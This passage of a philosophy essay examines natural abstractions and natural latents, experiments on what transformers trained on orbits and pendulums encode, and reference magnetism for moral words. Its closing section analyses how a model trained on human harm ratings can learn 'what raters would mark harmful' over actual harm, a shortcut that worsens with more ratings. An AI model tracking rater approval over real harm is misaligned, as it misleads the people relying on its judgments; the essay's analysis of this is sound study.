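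The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* points out that Dennett's criterion concerns a single record, and that the problem changes if we want to reproduce a statistical ensemble. The results of 1,000 fair coin tosses are incompressible, but a very short program that simulates a fair coin can generate more results of the same kind. This suggests looking for summaries that capture what different parts of a system have in common and ignore the rest.

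### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an independent AI researcher, has built a research programme on such summaries. His natural abstraction hypothesis holds that small summaries of complicated systems exist, and that a wide variety of minds and learning systems will come to use the same ones. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, illustrate the reasoning with a mouse fleeing from a cat. The mouse can't predict how the movements of individual hairs on the cat will affect it, because noise soon swamps their effects. The cat's position and direction do matter to the mouse, and would also matter to a dog, a person or a robot in the same room. Artefacts can be natural abstractions too, and cars probably are, although philosophers disagree about whether artefacts can be natural kinds.

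Chan, Lang and Jenner separate this claim about learners from a second claim, about which summaries they learn. The second is that natural abstractions are functions of information that a system stores redundantly, so that we can recover it from many places. For example, we can estimate how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of it, by averaging the velocities of the atoms there and measuring the distance to the axle, but we can't recover the velocity of a single atom from a patch on the other side of the gear.

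Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this idea into a definition. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of a system, and let Λ be a latent variable. Λ is a natural latent over X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** The parts are independent given Λ, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). Once we know Λ, neither part tells us anything more about the other.
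- **Redundancy.** Either part alone determines Λ, so that H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the average number of bits of uncertainty that remain.

Each condition can hold approximately. The mediation error is the number of bits that one part still reveals about the other when we know Λ, and the redundancy error is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after we see one part.

When a gas in a sealed container is at equilibrium, measuring either of two well-separated regions gives nearly the same temperature. Once we know the temperature, the positions and velocities of the molecules in one region tell us almost nothing about those in the other, because collisions have erased any other connection. Temperature is therefore an approximate natural latent over the two regions. Many systems have no such latent. A system with two parts, X₁ and X₂, has an exact one only if some function of X₁ always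 equals some function of X₂, and the parts are independent once we know that shared value.

### What the theorem proves about translation

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that if a latent Λ satisfies mediation and a latent Λ′ satisfies redundancy over the same parts, then Λ determines Λ′. To prove the exact case, we fix a value of Λ. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, but we can calculate Λ′ from either one and always get the same answer. Two independent quantities can be certain to match only if neither can vary, so Λ′ has only one possible value given Λ. In the approximate case, the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is at most the error in mediation plus the errors in recovering Λ′ from each part.

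To apply this to translation, suppose that Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- They agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂.
- They assign the same probabilities to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.
- Each model's latent satisfies mediation, so that it fully explains the connection between the parts.

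Given these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "if" follows directly from the theorem. For the "only if", X₁ itself satisfies mediation, because once we know X₁ we can learn nothing more about it from X₂. The same holds for X₂ with the roles reversed, so Bob could use either one as his latent. To be sure, Alice therefore needs a latent that can be recovered from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

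The guarantee holds in only one direction. If Alice tracks the temperature of the gas and Bob tracks the temperature along with the position of every molecule in the first region, Alice can find her variable in Bob's model, but Bob can't find all of his variables in hers. But if both use natural latents, each latent determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the result to check whether a concept will survive a change of theory. If an old theory's predictions about the two parts were right, a natural latent in that theory is a function of any latent that explains the same connection in a new theory.

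### A thousand flips of a coin

Suppose a coin has an unknown probability θ of landing heads, and we initially consider every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. We flip it 1,000 times. Let X₁ be the first 500 results and X₂ the last 500. Mediation holds exactly, because the flips are independent once we know θ.

For redundancy, we estimate θ from each half by the proportion of heads. The standard error of such an estimate is

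√(θ(1 − θ)/500)

which is largest when θ is 0.5, where it is √(0.25/500), or about 0.022. A coin with a bias of 0.6 might land heads 59 per cent of the time in one half and 62 per cent in the other. Either half therefore gives nearly the same value, and the bias approximately satisfies both conditions.

The exact bias θ has infinitely many digits, and 500 flips determine only about the first two, so the remaining uncertainty is infinite. We can instead ask which tenth of the range θ falls in (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2, and so on). Specifying the tenth takes about 3.3 bits, and after seeing one half of the flips we remain uncertain by about 0.4 bits on average, mostly because some biases lie close to a boundary. But mediation is no longer exact, because the two halves share about 3.4 bits of information and roughly 0.6 of these remain when we know only the tenth. Narrower ranges would reduce this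 mediation error but increase the uncertainty left after seeing one half. The theorem adds the errors up, so it guarantees only that another agent's latent leaves at most about 1.5 bits of uncertainty about the tenth, which is a loose bound for such a simple case.

A coarser variable is easier to recover. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 coin flips and ask whether heads or tails was in the majority. Seeing the second batch leaves, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. But the majority doesn't satisfy mediation. If one batch has 90 per cent heads, the next will probably have about 90 per cent too, which we couldn't predict from the majority alone.

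### Objections and replies

Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote before the 2025 theorem, and some of their criticisms apply less to it than to Wentworth's earlier results. Those results often concerned infinite limits, such as the information that survives at an unlimited distance. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise erases information about it long before that information could reach another galaxy, so a theory about the limit would leave the speed out. Wentworth accepted this criticism. The newer theorem largely answers it by giving error bounds for finite systems, although the coin example shows that these bounds can be weak.

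They also object that information theory ignores how a system encodes information. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose Bob's latent is the temperature scrambled by such a function. His variable and Alice's determine each other, so the theorem counts them as equivalent, but nobody could in practice recover hers from his. Wentworth agreed with this too and called it his main concern at the time. *Natural Latents* still proves only that a translation exists.

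This gap matters more for ranking properties than for communication. Being between 20 and 30 degrees is a function of temperature, and so is being either between 20 and 25 degrees or between 70 and 75. We can recover both properties from either region of the gas, so redundancy gives no reason to prefer the less gerrymandered one. Likewise, a gear's speed of rotation and its temperature are both redundant, but so is three times the speed plus twice the temperature. Under the full hypothesis, learners use a fairly discrete set of abstractions that excludes such mixtures, but Chan, Lang and Jenner note that none of the theorems supports this part.

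No theorem showed that learning systems acquire natural abstractions, but Wentworth and Lorell now offer an informal argument that they would. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between two parts, so a system with limited memory has reason to store it. It is also the largest variable that can be inferred from either part alone, so a system that can't rely on any single input has reason to track it. This makes convergence plausible where natural latents exist, but whether trained networks converge on them is an empirical question that the similarity scores in the previous section do not test directly. *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the natural abstraction hypothesis itself, as does an earlier essay arguing that natural abstractions depend on the observer.

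The objection that matters most for Lewis is that whether something is a natural latent depends on how the system is divided into parts. Chan, Lang and Jenner imagine two particles whose positions are either both positive or both negative, so the shared sign can be inferred from either position. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and in those terms the redundancy disappears. For example, if both particles lie near 1 or both near −1, with independent, normally distributed errors of equal variance, the sign can be inferred from the centre of mass, but the difference between the positions is independent of it. The shared sign is therefore a natural latent on one description and not on the other, although both contain the same information.

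Wentworth replies that physical things mostly affect their neighbours, which strongly favours dividing the world into regions of space and time. Variables that mix the states of five distant regions are, on his view, contrived. He adds, correctly, that it doesn't matter how we describe each region internally, since any reversible recoding of X₁ alone, or of X₂ alone, leaves both conditions unchanged. By contrast, stretching a model's activations can change how simple a property appears when measured with a probe. But Jenner answers that a centre of mass mixes the states of every particle in a large system and still seems a reasonable variable. So Wentworth needs a reason to prefer regions that goes beyond which variables physicists find useful to write down.

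### Redundancy and length of definition

Redundancy measures how widely information about which things have a property is spread through the world. This differs from how briefly the property can be defined, so a property can score well on one measure and badly on the other.

| | Short definition | Long definition |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to recover from separate parts** | The average kinetic energy of a gas | The species of an animal |
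| **Hard to recover from separate parts** | The velocity of one atom in a gear | The exact arrangement of the atoms in a speck of dust |

An animal's species scores well on redundancy because nearly all of its cells carry the same DNA, so a sample from either an ear or a paw is enough to identify it. Redundancy improves on Lewis's measure by explaining how a property with an enormous physical definition can still be easy to learn, and why learners with different senses and viewpoints would find the same property. In that respect, redundancy is closer to ease of reference, as Dorr and Hawthorne understand it, than to Lewis's definitions.

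But redundancy can also favour clearly unnatural properties. Suppose a printer stamps the same random 1,000-digit number on every page of a book, and the pages have nothing else in common. Each page reveals the number, and the pages are independent given the number, so it is a perfect natural latent over them. Yet the property of bearing that number is arbitrary. Training a model on such pages would encourage it to learn the number, just as networks learned the watermarks on handwritten digits.

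Populations raise a similar problem, because the general statistics of any large class are an approximate natural latent, whether the class is dogs or things that are either dogs or teaspoons. If we draw two large random samples from the class, we can estimate those statistics from either sample, and given the statistics the samples are independent, like the two halves of the coin flips. To explain why "dog" is the better class, we would have to add that we learn much more about something from knowing it is a dog than from knowing it is a dog or a teaspoon, which brings us back to compression.

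Redundancy, like lawlikeness, is contingent. If the printer had stamped each page with a different number, none of the numbers would have been redundant. If disease killed every elm but one, we could no longer learn about trees elsewhere from the elm's genetic sequence, but it would be odd to say that the disease had made being an elm less natural.

### Is the division into parts objective?

Whether a variable is a natural latent is an objective matter once we have fixed the parts, a probability distribution over their states and a tolerance for error, just as description length was objective once we had fixed a machine. We still need to know whether the world determines these inputs or we choose them.

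A follower of Lewis has a better answer here than in the case of machines. Lewis counted distances in space and time among the perfectly natural relations. If he was right, dividing a system into regions is not arbitrary, and dividing it by centres of mass is at best derivative. This answer relies on only a small part of the list of perfectly natural properties, whereas measuring definitional length requires the whole list, so we could test for redundancy without waiting for a final theory of physics.

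Locality doesn't determine the size of the regions. We can recover a coin's bias from 500 flips but not from one, so the bias passes the test when we divide the record into halves and fails when we divide it into single results. Temperature passes for regions that contain many molecules and fails for individual molecules. We could say that a property is natural at a certain scale, or prefer properties that pass over a wide range of scales, but Lewis's ranking doesn't depend on scale. Redundancy also depends on observers, because the probabilities in the theorem are beliefs that Alice and Bob share. To remove this dependence, we would have to replace the beliefs with physical chances or with frequencies, and frequencies depend on which cases we count.

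Redundancy favours green over grue only when we have chosen readings that respond to colour alone. Let the parts X₁ and X₂ be readings from two patches of the same stone, which may have been photographed before or after t. If the readings carry information about colour but not the date, we can recover from either patch whether the stone is green, but not whether it is grue. If they carry both, we can recover both properties, and the natural latent is the pair of colour and date, which contains the same information as the pair of grue and date.

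Different ways of dividing the evidence can also favour different meanings for a word such as "cruel". Suppose we have a long record of how someone has treated other people, and we divide it by year. If the person is consistently callous, each year reveals it, while the suffering they caused on a particular afternoon shows up in only one. Suppose instead that we take that afternoon alone and divide the evidence between two doctors who examined the victim separately. Each doctor's findings reveal the suffering, but neither set reveals much about the attitude of the person who caused it. Both divisions follow boundaries in space and time, so locality gives us no reason to prefer the one that favours callousness to the one that favours suffering.

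## Tests in physics, where the fundamental quantities are known

We can test a detector of naturalness on properties whose ranking we already know. Physics suits this test because Lewis took his examples of perfectly natural properties from it, and researchers who simulate a physical system know which quantities its equations contain. If models trained on the simulation encode those quantities more simply than gerrymandered alternatives, we have some reason to trust the same measurement elsewhere.

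### A transformer trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They recorded positions every week in half of the systems and every six months in the other half, and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position from the earlier ones. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position (R² above 0.9999).

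Newton's law of gravitation says that the force between two bodies is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out whether the model had learned anything like this, the researchers fine-tuned it, which means that they continued its training on a small new task. They supplied 1 per cent of the true forces along the orbits of our own planets, and the model predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the sizes of forces in about 10,000 systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

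F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

which leaves out distance altogether. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But cos(cos x) always lies between 0.54 and 1, while the true forces vary by a factor of many thousands, so the search may simply have been fitting noise in bad predictions.

A simple nearest-neighbour method recovered the correct law from all five samples when the researchers gave it the true masses, positions and velocities. This comparison is slightly unfair to the transformer, because a planet's positions carry almost no information about its mass, although the force depends on it. The planet's acceleration is GM/r², where M is the star's mass, so its own mass cancels out. To reduce this problem, the researchers gave the transformer two labelled forces from each test system. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with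 similar masses, whose motions in principle determine both masses, and obtained F ∝ m₁/e^r. This law is also wrong, so missing information about mass can't be the whole explanation. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) describes controls that are fairer in this respect, because all the models receive the same velocities and masses.

A broader test in the same study comes close to testing Lewis's link between naturalness and induction. The researchers made 100 small datasets, each with 100 points labelled by a simple function of the Newtonian quantities, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each. If those quantities were simple for the model, the copies should have made similar predictions for planets with similar masses, positions and velocities. Instead, they often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

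### Predicting an orbit without force or mass

Johannes Kepler could predict planetary positions decades before Newton explained them. A model could use the same method:

1. Use the earlier positions to find the ellipse on which the planet moves, with the star at one focus.
2. Use the spacing of those positions to find the area that a line from the star to the planet sweeps out in one interval. Kepler discovered that this area is the same in every interval.
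3. Move along the ellipse until the line has swept out that area again.

None of these steps involves a force or a mass. The star's mass affects how fast the planet moves, but the model can infer the speed from earlier positions. Vafa and colleagues generated their orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time. The shortest program for their data may therefore describe ellipses and contain no forces. If a detector based on description length favoured ellipses, it might be measuring description length correctly.

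Over short intervals, a model needs even less. If **r** is the planet's position relative to the star and Δt is the interval, then

**r**_next ≈ 2**r**_now − **r**_before − (Δt)²GM**r**_now/r³

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last corrects for gravity. If a planet is 20 astronomical units (AU) from a star like the sun, or 20 times the Earth's distance from the sun, gravity shifts its position by about 0.00004 AU in a week, but each of the model's bins is about 0.014 AU wide. Even over six months, the shift is less than two bins. The effect is much larger near the star, but the simulated orbits ranged evenly in size from 0.3 to 42 AU, so many predictions hardly depended on gravity.

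The researchers found something similar with the board game Othello. They took models trained to predict moves and fine-tuned them to output the board. The predicted boards were often wrong, but they often had exactly the same legal moves as the true boards. The original training rewarded only predicting moves, so the models could do well without distinguishing between boards with the same legal moves.

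### Two positions or a hundred

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the transformer's failure to the bins. The model starts with an unrelated random list of numbers for each bin, so it has to learn that bins 3,000 and 3,001 are next to each other. In the published model, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these lists with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues therefore trained new models on the coordinates themselves, and added noise to the training positions so that small errors would not build up.

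These models predicted orbits well, but a probe could read force from them precisely only when the researchers also reduced the number of earlier positions the models could use from 100 to 2. The table also converts R² into code length. A probe with normally distributed errors shortens the code for each label by ½ log₂(1/(1 − R²)) bits.

| Earlier positions available | R² for force | Bits saved | R² for the shape of the ellipse | Bits saved |
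|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | 5.0 | About 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 1.7 | About 0.998 | 4.5 |

Changing the model's memory thus reverses the ranking. Force should rank higher if we judge by length of definition. The force per unit of a planet's mass is GM/r², while half the length of its ellipse is 1/(2/r − v²/GM), where v is its speed. We can't avoid the wrong ranking by choosing the model that predicts best, because the models with longer memories predicted more accurately.

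Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew Newton's theory, on which the current position and the previous one are enough to determine the next. This choice may also make force easy to find for a less interesting reason. If we rearrange the formula for the next position, the acceleration is roughly

(**r**_next − 2**r**_now + **r**_before)/(Δt)²

This is a weighted sum of the correct output and the two inputs, so a linear probe could recover it from any accurate model whose activations preserve all three. The experiment did not test mass, because GM was 1 in every simulated system.

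### Quantities that a model encodes but does not use

A model may not rely on a quantity even if a probe recovers it with a perfect R². In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained a small network to predict a pendulum's next state from its current one. A linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy from the network's activations with an R² of 1.00. They then replaced only the part of the activations that encoded energy with the corresponding part from another state. The correlation between the change in energy and the resulting change in the prediction was −0.01. But when they trained a new output on the same activations to predict how far the pendulum would swing, the correlation was 0.97.

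The network can predict the pendulum's next state from its angle and speed without calculating its energy, whereas how far the pendulum will swing depends directly on energy. Liao and Cao acknowledge that replacing one direction may miss copies of the same information elsewhere, so a low correlation does not rule out that the network uses energy. However, the training objective also affected whether a network represented energy. In a network trained to predict the next state of a wave, the R² for energy was only 0.13, compared with 0.99 in one trained on a target that depended on energy.

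A quantity can also be hard to read from a model even when the data reveal it. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot finger pushing objects that looked identical but differed in mass, drag and stiffness. They could recover drag from the raw observations, but a linear probe recovered it only weakly from the world models' learned states. A detector that used such a probe might rank drag as unnatural merely because the models had not needed it.

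### What researchers built in

Earlier networks did recover some standard physical variables. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2018) describes SciNet, which learned from simulated weekly observations of the sun and Mars from Earth. Mars sometimes appears to move backwards, so its apparent angle changes in a complicated way. But if the planets move in circles at constant speed, the angles of Earth and Mars around the sun each increase by a fixed amount every week. The researchers required SciNet to find variables that change very simply over time, and it stored combinations of these two angles, although its data contained only angles seen from Earth.

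*Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) notes that SciNet's success depended on the hidden variables changing at a constant rate. It repeats the test with a network that learns both the hidden variables and their equations. Again, the network stored mixtures of the angles instead of each angle separately. The sum of two angles that increase steadily also increases steadily, so preferring variables that change simply over time gives no reason to favour either angle over the sum.

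Some networks find variables that physicists do not recognise. In 2022 Boyuan Chen and colleagues reported that a network trained on videos of a double pendulum needed roughly four variables, the number that physicists use, but only some of them resembled familiar quantities. An unfamiliar variable might be a natural property that we have missed or an arbitrary mixture of properties we already know.

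Vafa and colleagues also cite work from 2023 in which Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on orbits. Lemos and colleagues had built Newton's laws of motion into the network's design, and those laws already contain force and mass.

| Experiment | What the network encoded | What the researchers built in |
|---|---|---|
| SciNet | Mixtures of angles around the sun | Variables that change very simply over time |
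| Lemos and colleagues | Newton's law of gravitation | Newton's laws of motion |
| Liu and colleagues, short memory | Force | Direct coordinates, noise in training, two earlier positions |
| Liu and colleagues, long memory | The shape of the ellipse | Direct coordinates, noise in training, 100 earlier positions |

Liu and colleagues reply that their assumptions are very general. Under many laws besides gravitation, the future depends only on the immediate past, so limiting the model's memory does not give it the answer. A follower of Lewis could add that we should expect natural properties to appear in laws of this kind. This is a reasonable defence, but we would then need a theory of which general assumptions to build into a detector, and we would have to justify that theory without appealing to the results we wanted.

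### Equally good sets of primitives

Physics may not have a single right answer either, because physicists can state classical mechanics in several ways. For a pendulum at angle x with angular speed y, in units where its kinetic energy is T = y²/2 and its potential energy is V = 1 − cos x, all three standard formulations give the same acceleration.

| Formulation | Central quantity | Rule | Acceleration |
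|---|---|---|---|
| Newtonian | Force, −sin x | Acceleration equals force divided by mass (here 1) | −sin x |
| Hamiltonian | H = T + V | Acceleration equals −∂H/∂x | −sin x |
| Lagrangian | L = T − V | The rate of change of ∂L/∂y equals ∂L/∂x | −sin x |

In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) built networks that could use the Hamiltonian formulation, the Lagrangian formulation, or many others. For each physical system, a network learned a function S of position and velocity. It then calculated 172 terms, mostly from the derivatives of S, and a final layer shared by all the systems combined these terms to predict acceleration. The researchers classed a network as Hamiltonian if S resembled the sum of kinetic and potential energy, and as Lagrangian if S resembled the difference between them.

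When trained on just a spring or a pendulum, more than 90 per cent of the networks were Hamiltonian. As the researchers added harder systems, including an orbit and a spring that obeys special relativity, most of the networks became Lagrangian. Fu and colleagues point out that their choice of coordinates makes this shift unsurprising. The networks received positions and velocities, which suit the Lagrangian, whereas the Hamiltonian needs momentum. With velocities as inputs, the Hamiltonian form cannot reach a low error on the harder problems. As with green and grue, the choice of inputs favoured one candidate from the start, so the shift is not clear evidence that the Lagrangian is more natural.

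The paper's answer to its title question is yes, with caveats. Across 50 networks with different random seeds, the main direction of variation among the terms was strongly correlated. But on these simple systems, that direction was mostly the true acceleration, which every accurate network has to output. The correlation may therefore show little more than that the networks were all accurate.

The number of terms gives more reason to think a detector could work. One network trained only on a spring used about 42 terms where the correct equation needs one, because many different terms are proportional to each other for a spring. Those terms are not proportional on other systems. In another network, the number of significant terms for the spring fell from 20 to 6 as the researchers added more systems. Varied data thus eliminated many formulations that had fitted the spring equally well.

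A follower of Lewis can accept that several formulations are equally natural, or look for a reason to prefer one. Sider (2013), in *Symposia on Writing the Book of the World*, mentions an argument by Jill North that the Hamiltonian formulation is better because the space in which it describes motion has less structure than spacetime. He says that anyone who accepts her argument should conclude that its terms are the fundamental ones. We don't need to settle this to test a detector, since the rival quantities have short definitions in terms of each other (the Lagrangian, for instance, is 2T − H). A fair test would accept the primitives of any of the three formulations and penalize only clear errors, such as ranking schmass above mass.

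### Toy systems and large models

These experiments used small models and very narrow data, which limits what we can conclude from their failures. In Vafa and colleagues' main simulation, a planet's mass is useless for predicting its orbit, so training did not reward their model for learning it. If the data also covered collisions, springs and scales, defining mass would shorten the overall description, even counting the length of the definition. We therefore can't infer from the orbit experiments that a large model trained on many kinds of measurement would fail to encode mass.

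Large language models are a poor test, because they have learned from physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, then asked for the other values without saying that they were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Newer models might do much better, but they could do so by recognising Newton's law. To calibrate a detector, we would need large models trained on varied instrument readings and no human writing about physics.

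### How we know that mass is natural

Suppose someone runs that experiment and finds that the models encode mass more simply than schmass. This counts as a success only if we already know that mass is more natural. One could object that calibration is therefore either impossible or unnecessary, since it requires the knowledge that the detector was supposed to provide.

Scientists often calibrate an instrument on cases they can check another way, then use it on cases they can't. For example, they calibrated radiocarbon dating partly on tree rings, and can use it on wood whose rings match no known record. We can use physics to calibrate a detector of naturalness in the same way if we have some other way to learn which properties are natural in physics, and if the detector works the same way on the new cases.

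Sider's other method is to look for the best pair of a vocabulary and a theory stated in it, judged by how simply and powerfully the theory explains what we observe. Dorr, in *Reading ‘Writing the Book of the World’*, doubts that this can rule out even obviously unnatural concepts. He defines an object's mass* as the seventeenth root of its mass. If we replace "mass" with "mass*" throughout a good physical theory, the new theory has the same form and length. It is false, because a proton has 1,836 times the mass of an electron but only about 1.56 times the mass*. But the method was supposed to explain how we know such facts about mass, so we can't assume them when we apply it. We also can't appeal to the greater naturalness of mass, because we would then have to know which concepts are natural before we could use the method.

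Sider replies that a theoretical term means whatever uniquely fits the theory that introduces it. He distinguishes three ways in which "mass*" could get its meaning:

- **From the altered theory alone.** "Mass*" then has the same role as "mass" had in the original theory, so the two words mean the same thing.
- **From both theories and the definition together.** Nothing fits this combination, because the ratio for protons and electrons can't be 1,836 for both a quantity and its seventeenth root.
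- **From the definition alone.** The laws for mass* are then more complicated than those for mass. In Newton's law of gravitation, for example, we would have to replace each mass with mass* raised to the seventeenth power.

He gives a similar reply to Dorr's concept of Q-mass. An object's Q-mass is its mass if Q is true and zero otherwise, where Q is an unrelated sentence such as "The moon and the sun look about the same size from Earth." Laws stated in terms of Q-mass hold only if Q is true, so they are weaker than the laws for mass and no simpler.

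This reply is convincing for mass* and Q-mass, but some rivals are harder to rule out. Let w be 1 divided by an object's mass. Then "acceleration equals force divided by mass" becomes "acceleration equals w times force", which is no longer than the original. We need other laws to favor mass over w. For example, when we join two objects, their masses add, while the combined object's w is 1/(1/w₁ + 1/w₂). The best-pair method, like a trained model, may need a wide range of facts to separate such candidates.

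Dorr prefers to rely on what we already know about similarity, laws and reference. For instance, if natural properties are easy to refer to, we should expect physicists to have a word for mass. If mass* were the natural quantity, mass would be its seventeenth power, and it would be surprising that physicists had named mass instead. Sider agrees that this approach is reasonable and thinks we can use both. Dorr's approach suits a detector well because we could test the detector's rankings against several of the roles Lewis gave to naturalness. However, these tests would not be independent if human habits explained all of them.

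### Access and laws

The philosophers Tim Button and Jared Warren raise a more general objection, the access problem. Physicists are mostly right about masses because masses affect scales and orbits. But the naturalness of mass doesn't seem to affect anything. If schmass had been the natural quantity instead, apparently every measurement would have been the same, physicists would have written the same textbooks, and training would have produced the same networks. So even if we are right that mass is natural, we seem to be right only by luck.

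Dorr is not troubled by the worry that such facts are inaccessible, because he thinks naturalness is connected to things we can know about. If schmass were natural in the way imagined, objects with the same schmass would be more alike than objects with the same mass, and the fundamental laws would concern schmass. If we can know that neither is so, we can know that schmass is not natural. This reply succeeds if being natural consists in playing those roles. It is less secure for Sider, who treats structure as primitive and so has to explain why it is connected to those roles. He can say that we infer structure, as we infer electrons and other things we can't observe, because it helps to explain what we know. A sceptic will answer that naturalness, unlike electrons, doesn't affect our instruments.

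Bas van Fraassen raised a related worry about laws in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). On Lewis's account, the laws belong to the best system stated in perfectly natural terms. Scientists could therefore find a theory that was best by every standard they could apply and still miss the laws because their vocabulary was not natural. They would have no way to discover the mistake, and a detector calibrated on their physics would reproduce it.

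Lewis suggested in 1983 that physicists discover laws and natural properties together, because they posit the properties in order to state the laws. On this view, a theory's success is evidence, though fallible, for its vocabulary as well as its laws. Loewer avoids this risk of error, but only by giving up Lewis's claim that the fundamental properties are fixed in advance. Someone who keeps Lewis's view has to accept that a well-calibrated detector could still be wrong, which seems tolerable because we accept the same risk with every other instrument.

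### Graturalness

Shamik Dasgupta's argument in *Realism and the Absence of Value* (2018) would apply even if we had perfect access to naturalness. He imagines a community that sorts things by grue and bleen. They rank properties by graturalness, on which grue ranks above green. They think good theories use gratural terms, just as Lewis's followers think good theories use natural ones. Dasgupta asks why naturalness should have more authority over how we think than graturalness.

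It doesn't help to say that naturalness is itself natural and graturalness is not, because the other community can say that graturalness is gratural and naturalness is not. Calibration doesn't help either, because we would test our detector on mass and charge, they would test theirs on schmass and charge, and each could pass its own test.

One reply is that explanations of what we ought to do have to stop somewhere, and that it is a basic fact that we should reason in natural terms. The other community can make the same claim about gratural terms, but both can make it even if only one is right. This reply is consistent, though it will not persuade anyone who doubts that there is such a fact. Dorr's position suggests a more modest reply. He thinks people with very unnatural concepts miss some interesting and important truths but are not making a mistake. If so, naturalness can be objective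 without having the authority that Dasgupta questions.

The modest reply may be enough for a theory of meaning. If our words refer more easily to natural properties, then naturalness helps determine what we mean by them, whether or not we ought to prefer natural concepts. The other community could define its own relation linking words to gratural properties, but someone who asks what an English word refers to is not asking about that relation.

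## What learned simplicity selects for value words

Suppose that two communities both use the word "wrong" to criticise and forbid acts, but apply it to somewhat different ones. They seem to disagree about what is wrong. But if each community's word means whatever best fits its own use, they mean different things by "wrong" and do not actually disagree. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised this problem in the early 1990s with Moral Twin Earth, an imaginary planet much like ours. In their example, people on Earth judge acts by their consequences, while people on Twin Earth judge them by duties.

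In *Reference Magnetism as a Solution to the Moral Twin Earth Problem*, Dunaway and McPherson (2016) argue that the two words can refer to the same property if that property is natural enough. We can illustrate this with invented scores for how well two candidate properties fit each community's verdicts on 100 acts.

| Candidate for "wrong" | Fit with use on Earth | Fit with use on Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|
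| Having bad consequences | 95 | 80 |
| Violating a duty | 80 | 95 |

If the two properties are equally natural, each planet's word means the property that fits its use better. If having bad consequences gets more than 15 extra points for being more natural, both words mean having bad consequences. The people of Twin Earth are then mistaken about 20 of the 100 acts, and their disagreement with us is real.

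If Dunaway and McPherson are right, a detector would have to find a moral property that is more natural than its rivals by a wide enough margin to outweigh such differences in use. It would also have to find the same property whichever planet's writing we used to train the models. If it found a property based on consequences in models trained on Earth's books and one based on duties in models trained on Twin Earth's, it would only be measuring how each planet uses moral words.

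### Goodness as a primitive

Whether any moral property is that natural is a question for metaethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, non-naturalist realists may count goodness, betterness or moral permissibility as perfectly natural. Moore thought "good" stands for something "simple and unanalysable", unlike "horse", which he thought stands for something complex. If goodness is perfectly natural, it should attract reference strongly.

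Other philosophers could agree that moral properties have no short definition in other terms, but deny that they are perfectly natural. Wrongness might depend on harm, deceit, unfairness and many other considerations, each with its own weight and exceptions. It would then have a very long definition, as would countless similar properties that weigh the considerations slightly differently. None of these properties would be natural enough to give the words on both planets the same meaning.

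Trained models are unlikely to show which view is right. Philosophers on both sides usually accept that two acts can't differ morally without differing in some other way, so both views are compatible with the same moral labels on the same descriptions of acts. Even if goodness is perfectly natural, a network has to compute it from descriptions of pain, promises and so on, and the function it needs may be very complicated. A detector based on learned simplicity would then rank goodness too low. It could also rank charge too low if we trained the models on photographs, but we can fix that with an instrument that responds to charge. Because of the access problem, nobody knows how to build an instrument that responds to goodness.

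If a model does have a simple representation of something like a moral property, that representation is more likely to track a related property than the moral property itself. It may track a descriptive property that usually accompanies the moral one, such as causing pain, or a property of people, such as what they would condemn.

### Harmful and rated harmful

Suppose we want a model to recognise harmful advice, and we train it on the ratings of people who read each piece of advice for a minute. The model could learn either of two properties from these ratings, being harmful or being what human raters would mark harmful.

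| Advice | Harmful? | Would raters mark it harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| Drink bleach to cure a cold | Yes | Yes |
| Drink water when you are thirsty | No | No |
| Take a supplement that slowly damages the liver, which nobody has noticed yet | Yes | No |
| Follow these gory but correct steps to treat a deep wound | No | Yes |

"Harmful" and "rated harmful" agree wherever the raters are reliable, as in the first two rows. If the training examples include cases like the last two, "rated harmful" fits the labels better, because the labels record what raters marked. Suppose the raters are wrong about 5 per cent of 1,000 pieces of advice. In a two-part code, a rule for "harmful" needs about 290 bits to list the exceptions, while a perfect rule for "rated harmful" needs none. If the rule for "rated harmful" takes 2,000 more bits to state, its total code length becomes shorter after about 7,000 ratings.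 Collecting more ratings of the same kind therefore makes the problem worse, as it can with other forms of shortcut learning.

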